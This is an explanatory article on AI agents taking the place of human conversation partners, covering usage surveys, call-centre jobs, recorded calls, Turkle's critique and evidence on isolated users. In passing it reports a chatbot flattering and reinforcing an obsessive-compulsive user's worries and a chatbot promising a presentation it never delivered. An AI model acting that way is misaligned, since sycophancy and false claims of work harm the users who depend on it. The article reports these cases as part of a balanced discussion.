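# AI Agents in Place of Human Conversation Partners: Effects on Communication, Trust and Conflict

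## What it means for an AI agent to replace a person in conversation

A conversational agent is software that talks with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. The first ones, built in the 1960s, followed hand-written scripts. Most now run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. In the past few years, agents have taken over many conversations that people once had with call-centre staff, colleagues, advisers, friends and even partners. People disagree sharply about whether this damages human relations, helps those who had nobody to talk to, or does neither on its own.

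People use agents for different purposes. A task-oriented agent handles a specific task, such as a refund, a booking or a job interview. A companion chatbot serves as a friend, partner or confidant; Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, does many things, most of them practical. These uses overlap, so an agent's branding is a poor guide to the role it plays in someone's life. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT, some had Replika help with their writing and confided in ChatGPT.

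An AI agent can replace a person in conversation in three ways. First, a company can replace staff with an agent, and a customer who calls about a late parcel seldom has a say in this. Second, a user can choose to ask an agent something they would otherwise have asked a colleague, doctor or friend, who may never know. Third, a user can keep returning to an agent for company, so that it replaces a relationship and not just one conversation.

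Displacement means a fall in contact between people because an AI agent takes the time or the occasion for it. It is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the agent. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey from Elon University, includes a written answer from a person who tells a chatbot how depressed they are and puts on a fake smile for friends and family. Without the chatbot, that person might have told a friend, but they might equally have told nobody, in which case the chatbot displaced no conversation.

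### How many conversations, and of what kind

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in late 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Most people who use chatbots use them for practical things. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of adults search for information with them and 38% of employed adults use them for work, compared with 10% of adults who seek emotional support or advice and 4% who seek companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, twice the share of all adults, according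 to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Any single figure for AI adoption is somewhat suspect. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, polled Americans in May and found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that only half used chatbots at all. Growth over three months can hardly explain the gap, and much of it probably comes from differences in question wording and in how pollsters recruit respondents.

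Figures for companionship vary even more because surveys count different things. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of US adult internet users have "significant emotional or social interactions" with language models. That figure includes anyone who had used a model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common purpose was amusement, at 66% of the group, while only 20% had turned to AI when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of all US adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%.

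In Britain, too, many people occasionally turn to AI for companionship, but few do so regularly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults about seeking companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI. A third had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant. In the Elon group, also, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. Research limited to products sold as companions will therefore miss most of this use.

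Employment is the usual but rough proxy for how many conversations firms have automated. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs puts worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight showed a year-on-year fall. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which is suggestive but doesn't test whether chatbots caused it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) came closer to a causal test in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using US payroll records. After controlling for firm-wide shocks, they found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include customer service. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

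Trends in call-centre employment differ by country. In the Philippines, it nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT. AI may have contributed to some of the rest, since labour crosses borders more easily when language is less of a barrier, as the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune. Even a fall of 5% leaves many people answering telephones. But headcount may understate how many conversations have moved to AI, if AI agents take the short, easy calls and staff keep the long ones.

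### What surveys can show, and what takes a trial

Surveys can measure how many people use AI and what they think of it. Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of US adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents how chatbots affected their own relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. Both sets of answers could be accurate. People may not notice a slow change in themselves, or they may fear that others are being affected when they are not.

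Cause is harder to establish. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people. The chatbots may have made them lonely, they may have turned to chatbots because they were already lonely, or an illness that keeps them at home may have caused both. Surveying more people would not show which explanation is right.

A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot's behaviour affects the people who use it. Kirk and colleagues prepared five versions of one language model that differed in relationship-seeking, the tendency to act like a friend by showing warmth, humour and personal interest and by claiming to have feelings. They randomly assigned each participant to one version, and participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment made the groups alike on average at the start, in loneliness and in everything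 else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck therefore comes from the version, but only if people do not drop out selectively (here 89% finished). We can learn little from comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one about how either compares with a friend, and four weeks may be too short for habits to form.

Trials measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The SD is the usual spread of scores in a group, and the conversion is a simple division:

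effect in SD = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) ÷ SD

On a loneliness scale from 0 to 100 where scores typically lie about 20 points from the average, a treatment that lowers loneliness by 4 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD). By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD means the average treated person is less lonely than about 58% of untreated people, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. An effect this small could still matter across a billion users, even though one person would hardly notice it.

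### Why people treat computers socially

The worry that talking with software might alter manners or trust relies heavily on a finding from the 1990s by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues that "computers are social actors". As *Moving Ahead With Human-Machine Communication* (Fortunati and Edwards, 2021) summarises it, people treat computers in some of the ways they treat humans because they mindlessly apply the social rules they use with each other. People can do this even when they know they are dealing with a machine, so the claim does not require full anthropomorphism, in the sense of a considered belief that the machine has feelings or intentions.

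Reeves and Nass used evolution to explain why people respond socially to media. They argued that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain evolved an automatic response to social behavior, which modern media now trigger. People correct this response only when they stop to think, which they usually don't do.

Later scholars have qualified this account. Gambino, Fox and Ratan argued in 2020 that people may develop scripts specific to machines, as well as applying the ones they use with humans. Fortunati and Edwards doubt that machines fool our evolved brains so easily. They point out that humans have long experience of fiction, and that a reader who cries over a novel has agreed to suspend disbelief rather than made a mistake. They add that a machine may stand for a person as a flag stands for a nation. Some of their women students were deliberately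 polite to Alexa because they were dismayed by classmates' sexist abuse of female-voiced assistants.

If people apply the same social rules to everybody and everything, being rude to a chatbot is practice for being rude to people, but if they keep a separate script for machines, the habit may not carry over. The 1990s research cannot settle which account fits current agents, which invite a social response far more than desktop computers did. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine interaction at Syracuse University, told Newsday that chatbots are "giving off social cues" and can also exchange information.

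### Three phone calls

People in conversation constantly check whether each turn fits the one before it and judge what kind of speaker they are talking to, though they rarely notice doing either. When a turn doesn't fit, someone has to fix the problem by asking again, rephrasing or correcting a slip. Conversation analysts, who study talk turn by turn, call this repair. Three recorded calls show how this work shifts when one party is, or might be, a machine.

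In the first call, Duplex, Google's system for making bookings by telephone, rings a hair salon and asks for an appointment. Google played the call to an audience of developers in 2018 to introduce the system. The woman who answers signals that she needs a moment, Duplex says a brief "mhm" with a rising pitch, and she goes quiet for 2.7 seconds while she looks. They then settle on a time without having to repair any misunderstanding. The "mhm" gives her just enough evidence that the caller has heard her, and she assumes the caller is a person. The developers, who knew it was a machine, laughed loudly at the "mhm". Google had every reason to pick a call that went well.

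In the second call, both speakers were human. A technology outlet recorded a dinner reservation at a restaurant and published it as a test of Duplex. Viewers searched the recording for signs of a robot and pointed to a 1.5-second pause near the start and a request that came too directly after a brief opening. One commenter joked that this was just a human speaking to a human, and another replied that the technology had fooled him. The first commenter was right, because Google also used human callers to train the system, and this was one of them. At one point the caller began "it's" and corrected it to "Her first name is Anna". Everyone makes corrections like this, but a suspicious listener could take even that for a software bug. Part of the problem was a lack of disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Critics had faulted Google because Duplex did not identify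 itself in the demonstration, and after that listeners had reason to doubt any voice on such a call.

In the third call, a person talks to a machine without knowing it. "Lenny" is a set of recordings in the voice of an old man, which people use to waste telemarketers' time. It greets the caller, waits for a second and a half of silence, and plays the next phrase. In an early phrase, the old man apologizes that he can barely hear. This sounds like a request for repair, so the caller tries to fix the problem. After a few more stock phrases, twelve others play in a loop until the caller hangs up. Merve Sahin, Marc Relieu and Aurélien Francillon transcribed 200 of these calls. The calls lasted ten minutes on average, and the caller said outright that the other party was an automated system in only 5% of them. One woman, trying to book an air-conditioning service, asked for his first name eight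 times. Callers explained the repetitions by changing their idea of the man ("I think this guy is senile") long before they doubted that he was real.

Lenny understands nothing, yet callers supplied enough understanding for two. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had found something similar in the 1960s without any computer. He had ten students put yes-or-no questions about a personal problem to a supposed counsellor, whose answers came from a table of random numbers. The students mostly heard sensible advice. When doubts took hold, though, the answers turned into mere noise for them and they lost the will to go on. Telemarketers who saw through Lenny reacted in much the same way, since there was no longer anyone to sell to. (One stayed on for another 20 minutes to experiment with it.)

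Three calls are too few to show how often this happens, and a current language model can resolve real misunderstandings, while Lenny could only pretend to misunderstand. But even with better software, people cannot take as much for granted with an agent as they can with each other. Two people can each assume that the other has something at stake and will share the work of being understood. With an agent, that assumption may be false even when the conversation flows smoothly, and a person who learns this afterwards has to reinterpret the whole conversation.

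### When the exchange goes wrong

Human-machine conflict is an exchange in which a person and an agent obstruct or attack each other. The term does not imply that the agent has feelings. The most common form is friction over service. Communication researchers at the University of Amsterdam note that people find service chatbots convenient but get annoyed when the chatbot fails to understand their problem. Customers often then want a handover to a human worker, and the friction gets worse if that isn't possible.

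Another form is people's abuse of agents, such as the insults to voice assistants that upset Fortunati and Edwards's students. The remaining form is hostile or obstructive conduct by an agent. Lenny is a mild example. Its makers designed it to obstruct, and most people would side with them. Escalation means that the tone worsens from one turn to the next, and it can happen in any of these forms.

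### Three views of the change

Kirk and colleagues describe the psychological effects of social AI use as "hotly contested", and its effects on social life are contested too. One view is that AI agents replace human contact and make the remaining conversations between people more mechanical. Another is that agents help people who don't get what they need from human conversation because they are isolated, ashamed, or unable to get anyone to answer the phone. A third view is that AI conversation is not inherently harmful or beneficial, and that the harm comes from business choices and design, such as a support line with no way to reach a human, or a model with strong sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

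The views differ most clearly on how agents change the way people spend their time. If agents crowd people out, users should spend less time with others after they start using one. If agents mainly serve isolated people, time with an agent should replace time alone. Defenders of the design view expect the answer to vary by product. The views also differ on loneliness, though much depends on the comparison, since talking to a chatbot could easily be better than spending the evening alone but worse than seeing a friend.

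Carry-over is a habit, tone or expectation that people form with a machine and then bring to their dealings with other people. Agents can coarsen talk between humans, as the crowding-out view claims, only if carry-over occurs, and the old dispute about social rules gives no firm prediction of whether it does. Trust raises a related difficulty, since the caller at the restaurant lost credibility because of a machine that was not on the line. In customer service, the views differ on whether people miss the staff themselves or only a competent answer. They also differ on how much of the hostility in an exchange comes from talking to a machine and how much from what its owner has told it to do.

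## The case that AI agents crowd out human contact and make talk more mechanical

People who hold this view can accept that a single chat with an agent does no harm, or even some good. They worry about the effect over years, as thousands of such chats replace conversations between people. The best-known statement of the view is in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) by Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist and ethnographer who has studied since around 1980 how computers change people's ideas of themselves. Other researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms and tested some of them in experiments, but the rest are still only theory.

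### How contact would fall away

The argument starts with conversations that seem trivial, such as asking a pharmacist about a cough syrup, complaining about the rain to a bus driver, or getting a colleague to fix a spreadsheet. On this view, such exchanges do much to make people feel at home in a place, because they remind people that others notice and sometimes need them. Turkle, in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, looks for empathy in settings as ordinary as the family table and the garden club, though she asserts this more than she argues for it. A long wait on hold with a parcel company probably does little for anyone's sense of belonging, so the effect depends largely on which exchanges disappear.

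Most of these chats happen only because somebody needs something. If an agent can explain the cough syrup or fix the spreadsheet, the chat doesn't happen. Even people who like their colleagues have reason to ask the agent, because it is quicker and doesn't interrupt anyone. But the colleague also loses a conversation, without having chosen to. In an office where most people ask the agent first, someone who would rather ask a person may start to feel like a nuisance. The argument is weaker if people spend the time they save with friends, and researchers have tested this by having people go without AI for a while.

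An agent that is always available and never needs anything may also make people seem demanding by comparison. Thompson, in *The Looming Social Crisis of AI Friends and Chatbot Therapists*, quotes someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose husband finds the condition irritating and whose brother answered one worry with a sarcastic cartoon. ChatGPT would typically discuss the worry and praise the person for asking. That makes the chatbot easier to turn to, but it also feeds the compulsion, which is bad for the patient. The relatives' responses, though unkind, did not do this. Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that "we start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver".

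The last step in the argument is that social skills fade with disuse. People need practice to sit through a silence, to apologise, or to notice that a friend has stopped listening. The worry for children is that they never learn these skills. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay on Turkle's book, contrasts a child who slowly wins the trust of a scared puppy with one who says something nice to a robotic pet and gets affection at once. Turkle also reports that teachers see students who struggle to put themselves in another child's place, but teachers can't easily tell the effect of chatbots from the effects of phones or the pandemic.

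The steps reinforce each other. When people have fewer occasions to talk, they get less practice, conversation becomes harder, and the agent becomes more appealing. If that is right, a small initial shift could grow into a large one. But the argument depends on every step, and if people spend the time they save with friends, the cycle may never start.

### Turkle on conversation without reciprocity

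Turkle's main objection to chatbots is that a machine "has no stake in the conversation". It cannot feel pain, risks nothing, and has no life in which the user plays a part. She calls what it offers "pretend empathy". She argues that empathy is also something a person gives, by imagining someone else's situation and staying with them when it gets boring or hard, and that giving it changes the giver. A chatbot user never has to return the attention they receive, so even a flawless performance that made them feel better would leave that part out. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports a talk in which she described the result as "the feeling of intimacy without the demands of reciprocity".

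Turkle reached this view partly by studying toys. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, needed feeding and cleaning, and children grew attached to them by looking after them. "We nurture what we love," she writes, "but we love what we nurture." People also grow attached to chatbots, which require little of this care.

Turkle wants to protect friction, meaning the disagreement, ambivalence and awkwardness of dealing with someone who is different. In 2023 she suggested to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that psychotherapy was surely an area where a machine had no standing. Schmidt replied that a chatbot would have every paper on anxiety at its disposal, and that the accumulated knowledge of billions must beat the knowledge of one person. He has a point if conversation is a way to get information, but more papers will not help if part of its value is that the other person has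 also lost someone or been afraid.

Turkle's evidence comes mostly from interviews and observation, which are useful for learning what chatbots mean to people but not for measuring how many people they affect. At a college reunion in 2024, she demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT and then explained why it could not know or hear anyone. In the following days, her classmates asked her to help them put it on their phones. The story shows how strong the appeal is, but it isn't evidence of harm. The scale of use is also in doubt. According to the description of *Artificial Intimacy* on Turkle's website, nearly one-third of US adults rely on AI for companionship and emotional support, about three times the share Pew found using chatbots for emotional support.

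### Four possible harms, and a lower opinion of people

Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, break the worry into four parts that researchers can test separately:

- People may socialise less, for instance because a chatbot provides some of the benefits of a relationship without the effort of keeping one up.
- People may value others less, for instance because humans seem less competent next to a chatbot.
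- People who treat chatbots coldly or abusively may start to treat humans worse, which is a form of carry-over.
- People who rely on chatbots to help them deal with others may get worse at doing so themselves. Keeler and Murphy call this "use it or lose it".

They present these harms as possibilities that need research. The harms can also occur separately. Someone might see friends as often as before but think less of them, or still think well of everyone while a chatbot drafts all their difficult messages. A study that measures only time spent with friends would miss both harms.

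Research on dehumanisation, which means seeing people as less than fully human, suggests another way agents could lower people's opinion of each other. *AI induced dehumanization* proposes that people credit an agent with something like a human mind when it has social and emotional abilities. The agent and real people then seem to belong to the same category, so people judge both by a common standard, and their view of real people drifts down towards their lower view of the machine. Psychologists call this assimilation. For example, someone who would normally rate a shop assistant's humanness at 95 out of 100 might rate it at 90 after dealing with a warm chatbot that they rate at 50.

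PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five main experiments that support this idea, using humanoid robots and customer service chatbots. The researchers found that this dehumanization led to various forms of mistreatment of employees. The effect weakened when the agent seemed clever but not emotional. It reversed when the agent had abilities no human has, because people then put it in a separate category and humans seemed more human by comparison. Kim, one of the researchers, says in LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* that people may come to treat real humans as "less deserving care and respect".

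This differs from Keeler and Murphy's worry about cold treatment, and the two problems could need opposite remedies. A less humanlike agent should cause less assimilation, but people may be ruder to it. Agents could also affect how people see themselves. Manseau (2025), in *Investigating the Dark Side of Human-like Conversational Agents*, studies this as self-dehumanisation and uses a simulation to explore how humanlike agents might change collaboration at work.

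### Robotoid humanness

Selcen Ozturkcan, Jean-Paul Peronard and Inci Toral-Manson give the most detailed version of the claim that talk becomes more mechanical, in a paper published in *AI & Society* in August 2026. They use the term "robotoid humanness" for a gradual drift in which customers feel most fluent and most correct when they fit a machine's pace, its logic and what it can read. Tangermann (2026) sets out the three stages of this process in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*.

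In the first stage, a customer enters what the researchers call a "synthetic social reality". The agent remembers earlier exchanges and sounds sympathetic, so the customer starts to treat the contact as a social one. In the second, the system builds a statistical picture of the customer, which the researchers describe as a "distorted reflection". In the third, the customer adjusts to match that picture. For example, a woman complains that her parcel arrived late, wet and on the day of a funeral. The agent handles "late" and "damaged" well but has no useful response to the funeral, so next time she leaves such details out. According to the theory, after enough of these exchanges she also starts to see herself as someone whose problems fit into categories.

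Companies build agents that copy human speech and emotional cues to win trust, and people tend to copy whoever they are talking to, often without noticing. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* describes the result as a feedback loop. The researchers explain how this loop could affect even a person's identity using predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly makes predictions, including about the self, and corrects them against what happens. Other people supply varied and sometimes unwelcome corrections, whereas algorithmic feedback, the researchers argue, is "engineered to converge".

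The paper is entirely theoretical, and the researchers did not test anyone, as Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. In its announcement, the university nevertheless says that the research "has found" effects on how consumers see themselves, and some headlines made stronger claims.

According to Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), the theory predicts that people who repeatedly talk with AI will express themselves more clearly, consistently and predictably, and that the effect will be strongest with the most humanlike agents. The researchers also expect this drift to speed up when systems steer people towards their past choices, when people let AI write their emails and dating profiles, and when people accept affirmation on demand as a relationship.

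Toral-Manson sees early signs that talk is becoming more mechanical. People change how they speak to voice assistants, and they write job applications for the software that screens them. This is weak evidence, because the theory requires these habits to last when people aren't dealing with a machine. People also simplify their speech for toddlers and tourists without speaking that way to everyone else. Another of Toral-Manson's signs is that writers now avoid certain words so that nobody mistakes them for a chatbot, but this seems to be evidence against the theory.

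The theory may also be a poor fit for its own setting, customer service. Toral-Manson expects little effect on someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day about train times, and more on someone who talks to one every night about their day. Most customer service is much more like asking about train times. Language models also handle rambling far better than the old telephone menus that only accepted "yes" or "no", so customers may have less reason to talk like machines than they did ten years ago.

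### The same advice for everybody

Agents could also make people more alike without making any one of them more robotic. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "AI delegation" to mean basing a consequential decision on an AI's answer with little checking, comparison or independent thought. Asking for background information does not count. Their examples include a person who consults a chatbot about a failing relationship when they would once have talked to a trusted friend.

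One concern is a "monoculture of advice", in which many people rely on the same model. Suppose 100 people face the same decision, and any adviser has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If each person asks a different friend and the friends err independently, about 20 people get bad advice. If all 100 ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is an 80% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 20% chance that everybody does. The average number of people who get bad advice is the same, but in the second case nobody has a neighbour who heard something different. Earlier work on algorithms suggests that a group can be worse off sharing one adviser, even if that adviser is more accurate than the ones it replaces.

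AI may also make what people say less varied. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which generative AI improved individual stories or ideas but made them more similar to each other, and words typical of language models already appear in academic writing and podcasts. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers train models on what people write and do, people act on the models' output, and their behaviour becomes training data for the next models. Filtering machine-written text out of the data would not break this loop, because it cannot recover what people would have said without AI.

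The 100 people in the example are an extreme case. Real users describe their problems differently, use different products and often ignore what they hear. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say any of this could weaken the effect, and add that AI may expose some people to options they would never have considered. They also concede that nobody knows how common delegation is, since most studies measure willingness or use rather than observing decisions.

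### The telephone, social media and the same old fear

In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), Turkle distinguishes three stages: people first talked to each other, then talked to each other through machines, and now just talk to machines. This is the basis of her reply to the objection that the telephone was also expected to end visiting, since a telephone still connects two people. A related objection is that social media was expected to end friendship, yet people still have friends. Turkle writes about an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who uses one phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT, and who thinks of them as the same kind of thing. He would hardly know his grandparents without the phone, but that benefit comes from talking to people and doesn't support the case for chatbots.

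She thinks the fears about social media were right, and calls it "our gateway drug to conversations with machines" because it taught people to reach for a screen when they felt sad or bored. This reply will only persuade people who already believe that social media did serious damage. It also makes the danger from chatbots look less new, since she had already found in her fieldwork in the 2010s that people were turning to text to avoid the stress of talking face to face. If people were avoiding conversation before chatbots could hold one, the use of chatbots may be partly a symptom of that avoidance.

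She responds similarly to the argument that agents fill in where there are too few therapists or carers. She says the shortage exists because governments cut funding while money went to data centres, and that the technology industry often makes a problem worse and then sells the cure. Her explanation may be fair, but it does not help someone who needs a therapist this month.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare AI with the printing press, which also shaped what people thought and therefore what was worth printing next. Print did this over generations and left a record that historians could study, whereas chatbots may do it within months, in private conversations that hardly anyone else sees. Television may be a closer precedent than print or the telephone, since it also let people spend an evening without company. But television couldn't hold a conversation with viewers, so we can't learn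 much from its history about the effects of machines that can.

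## The case that AI agents help people whom human conversation fails

Turkle compares chatbots with an attentive friend. Defenders of AI agents reply that many people who turn to an agent have no such friend. Their alternative is a phone queue, a receptionist with ten people waiting, an official who dislikes their accent, or nobody at all. An agent could listen much less well than a good friend and still be better than any of these.

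### Compared with what?

Suppose a conversation with a person is worth 10 points to someone, the same conversation with an agent is worth 4, and no conversation is worth 0. If 70 of 100 people who use an agent would otherwise have talked to nobody, those 70 gain 280 points in total. The other 30 would have talked to a person, so they lose 6 points each, or 180 in total. The group gains 100 points overall. With these values, the agent does net harm only if more than 40% of its users would otherwise have talked to a person.

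These numbers are invented, but they illustrate much of the disagreement. People who agree that a friend is better than a chatbot can still disagree about how many users had a friend to call. The example omits the friend's loss of a conversation and the harm an agent can do, as ChatGPT did when it reinforced a user's compulsion. It also overstates the value of many human conversations, which are worth far less than 10, and a contemptuous one may be worse than none.

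### Someone to ask at any hour

People can talk to an AI agent when their friends are asleep and clinics are closed. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed more than 5,000 Reddit posts from forums on AI companions, mental health, religion and related subjects. Posters liked being able to talk to agents anonymously at any time, without being judged or burdening their friends. One worked odd hours, usually came home to nobody, and had begun to look forward to the evening's chat. Another didn't want to burden friends but found that keeping quiet made things worse.

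One less positive account came from a poster who had cried to an AI character while depressed. The poster found it comforting until it switched to standard crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. Most of the posts that Huang and colleagues quote concern companion apps such as Character.AI. People who got nothing from an agent are probably underrepresented, because they have little reason to join a forum about one.

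Agents can also switch languages, which matters to a patient whose clinic has no interpreter that day. Jargon can exclude people much as a foreign language does. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a parent in Singapore describes not knowing what to ask about support for an autistic son. After using AI, the parent felt able to test clinicians' expertise. Here the agent made a conversation with professionals possible rather than replacing it.

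### Less fear of being judged

Some people who have someone to talk to would still prefer a machine, because they don't expect it to think less of them. To test this, Jana Holthöwer, a marketing researcher at the University of Groningen, and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, asked students to collect a free sample of either an embarrassing product, such as haemorrhoid cream or a chlamydia test, or an ordinary one, such as hand cream. The students could choose a room with a human assistant or one with a service robot, and had to name the product to whichever was there.

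Two of the other experiments used the same comparison. In one, Facebook advertisements offered British users an online chat with a robot or a human adviser, about either obesity or fitness. In the other, people looked at a photo of a pharmacy with a robot or a human in it and imagined collecting antibiotics for a sexually transmitted disease or an ear infection.

| Experiment | Outcome | Embarrassing: robot | Embarrassing: human | Less embarrassing: robot | Less embarrassing: human |
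|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sample (98 students) | Share who chose each | 75% | 25% | 32% | 68% |
| Facebook advertisement (11,815 users) | Share of views that led to a click | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.93% | 0.73% |
| Pharmacy photo (407 people) | Intention to buy there, from 1 to 7 | 5.48 | 5.15 | 5.24 | 5.94 |

Most students went to the human for the ordinary products, so they were not simply curious about the robot. In the pharmacy experiment, people who imagined buying the embarrassing medicine rated how judged they felt at 4.10 out of 7 with the human and 2.77 with the robot. Despite this big difference, their intention to buy differed by only a third of a point. The Facebook result is also weak. It amounts to about 15 extra clicks if the four groups were equal in size and each person saw the advertisement once.

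Another pharmacy experiment, with 703 people, compared a more lifelike robot with a plainly mechanical one. When the medicine was embarrassing, people felt more judged by the lifelike robot (2.87 against 2.34) and were less willing to buy from it. Companies that make their agents as humanlike as possible may therefore bring back the discomfort that customers hoped to avoid.

A separate team's study, reported in SERVSIG's *can robots be better than humans* (2021), also found that people preferred robots in embarrassing situations, this time as imagined receptionists in clinics. Most conversational agents, however, have no body. The best evidence on chatbots comes from *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 327 studies of how customers respond to machines and to human staff. On average, customers responded slightly better to people. Embarrassing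 settings improved responses to chatbots relative to staff by enough to outweigh that average preference. Surprisingly, they made no reliable difference for robots, which Holthöwer and van Doorn had tested.

I would put moderate weight on the chatbot result.

 

Fewer than one in ten of the measured effects came from an embarrassing setting, and about 70% of the studies used imagined scenarios. The search for studies ended in June 2023, before most people had talked to a current language model.

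Freedom from judgement also has a drawback. In a summary of her dissertation, Holthöwer reports that people feel less threatened by criticism from a robot than from a human, but that a robot's praise also has less effect on them. People are more likely to follow a robot's advice when the robot gives it on behalf of a human. Patients who find it easy to tell a machine that they skipped their exercises may feel little pressure to do them next time.

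### What daily users say they gain

Beacock and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore over several months in 2025. Participants recorded video diaries and gave two-hour interviews at home or at work. Forty of them mainly used ChatGPT, so we can learn more about general-purpose assistants from their accounts than from the Reddit posts.

Among other things, they described emotional support. Angela, an American with several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and used it to talk about grief, men and trouble at work. A musician said her chatbot reminded her of her good qualities. A German man who relied on a chatbot while coping with a new diagnosis was glad of the support but feared he might "drift away completely".

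The researchers found that people kept using chatbots because they felt more able to take meaningful action to shape the world around them, and that this sense of agency mattered more than trust. Rhonda, who runs a small business, was using a chatbot that said it would make her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She had to make it herself, but she kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

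People with the least stable lives gained the most. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends, used AI mostly for paperwork and saw no use for an emotional connection with it. The baseline argument predicts this pattern, but Angela's case is harder to classify. She said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT", and an outsider cannot tell whether the chatbot filled a gap left by that friendship or made the friendship easier to let go.

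The study is limited because it included only daily users, which left out people who gave up on chatbots after a bad error. The researchers also stress that feeling more capable is different from being more capable. Google funded the study and employs several of them. Still, at least one participant said AI gave her more time with people. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, spent the time it saved her on two-hour lunches with colleagues.

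### Practice for conversations with people

An agent lets people practise a conversation and make mistakes before they have it with a person. Someone can try ten ways of asking for a pay rise, for example, without their manager hearing the failed attempts. Huang and colleagues report that people use language models to rehearse difficult conversations. In the study by Beacock and colleagues, a salesman described giving a chatbot an interviewer's personality profile to work out how the interview might go.

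Charmaine, a participant in Singapore, used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings. She said that, because of AI, male colleagues began to take her more seriously and her pay rose.

However, having an agent draft messages is different from practising with it, and Keeler and Murphy worry that drafting will make people's own skills fade. Lila, an American participant, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT and came to believe that whatever it produced was far better than anything she could write. Whether people have learned from an agent shows in how they manage without it. Charmaine's colleagues told her that she spoke differently, which suggests that she had learned something, but her growing experience in the job could also explain the change. Practice also depends on how realistically the agent responds. A person who has rehearsed a break-up with a chatbot that is always patient may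 be unprepared for someone who shouts or cries.

### Check-in calls to older people in South Korea

In late 2024 an AI agent nicknamed Talking Buddy phoned Chung Yun-hee, a South Korean woman in her seventies, while she was vomiting and in such severe abdominal pain that she managed only a few words. A human caller would surely have noticed the problem too, but no human was calling. The agent alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026).

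Naver, the company behind the agent, launched its check-in calls in a district of Busan in 2021. About three years later, 128 of South Korea's 229 cities, counties and districts had them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. The calls last a few minutes and cover topics like sleep, medicines and mood. Some people play the piano for the agent or invite it to lunch, though they know it is a bot.

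The calls are also the clearest example of the argument that if a machine makes routine calls, social workers can spend their time on people in trouble. Naver makes this claim in Futurium's *AI for people*, but it has a commercial interest in the service. The claim also leaves out the effect on social workers, who may find the job more exhausting without any easy conversations.

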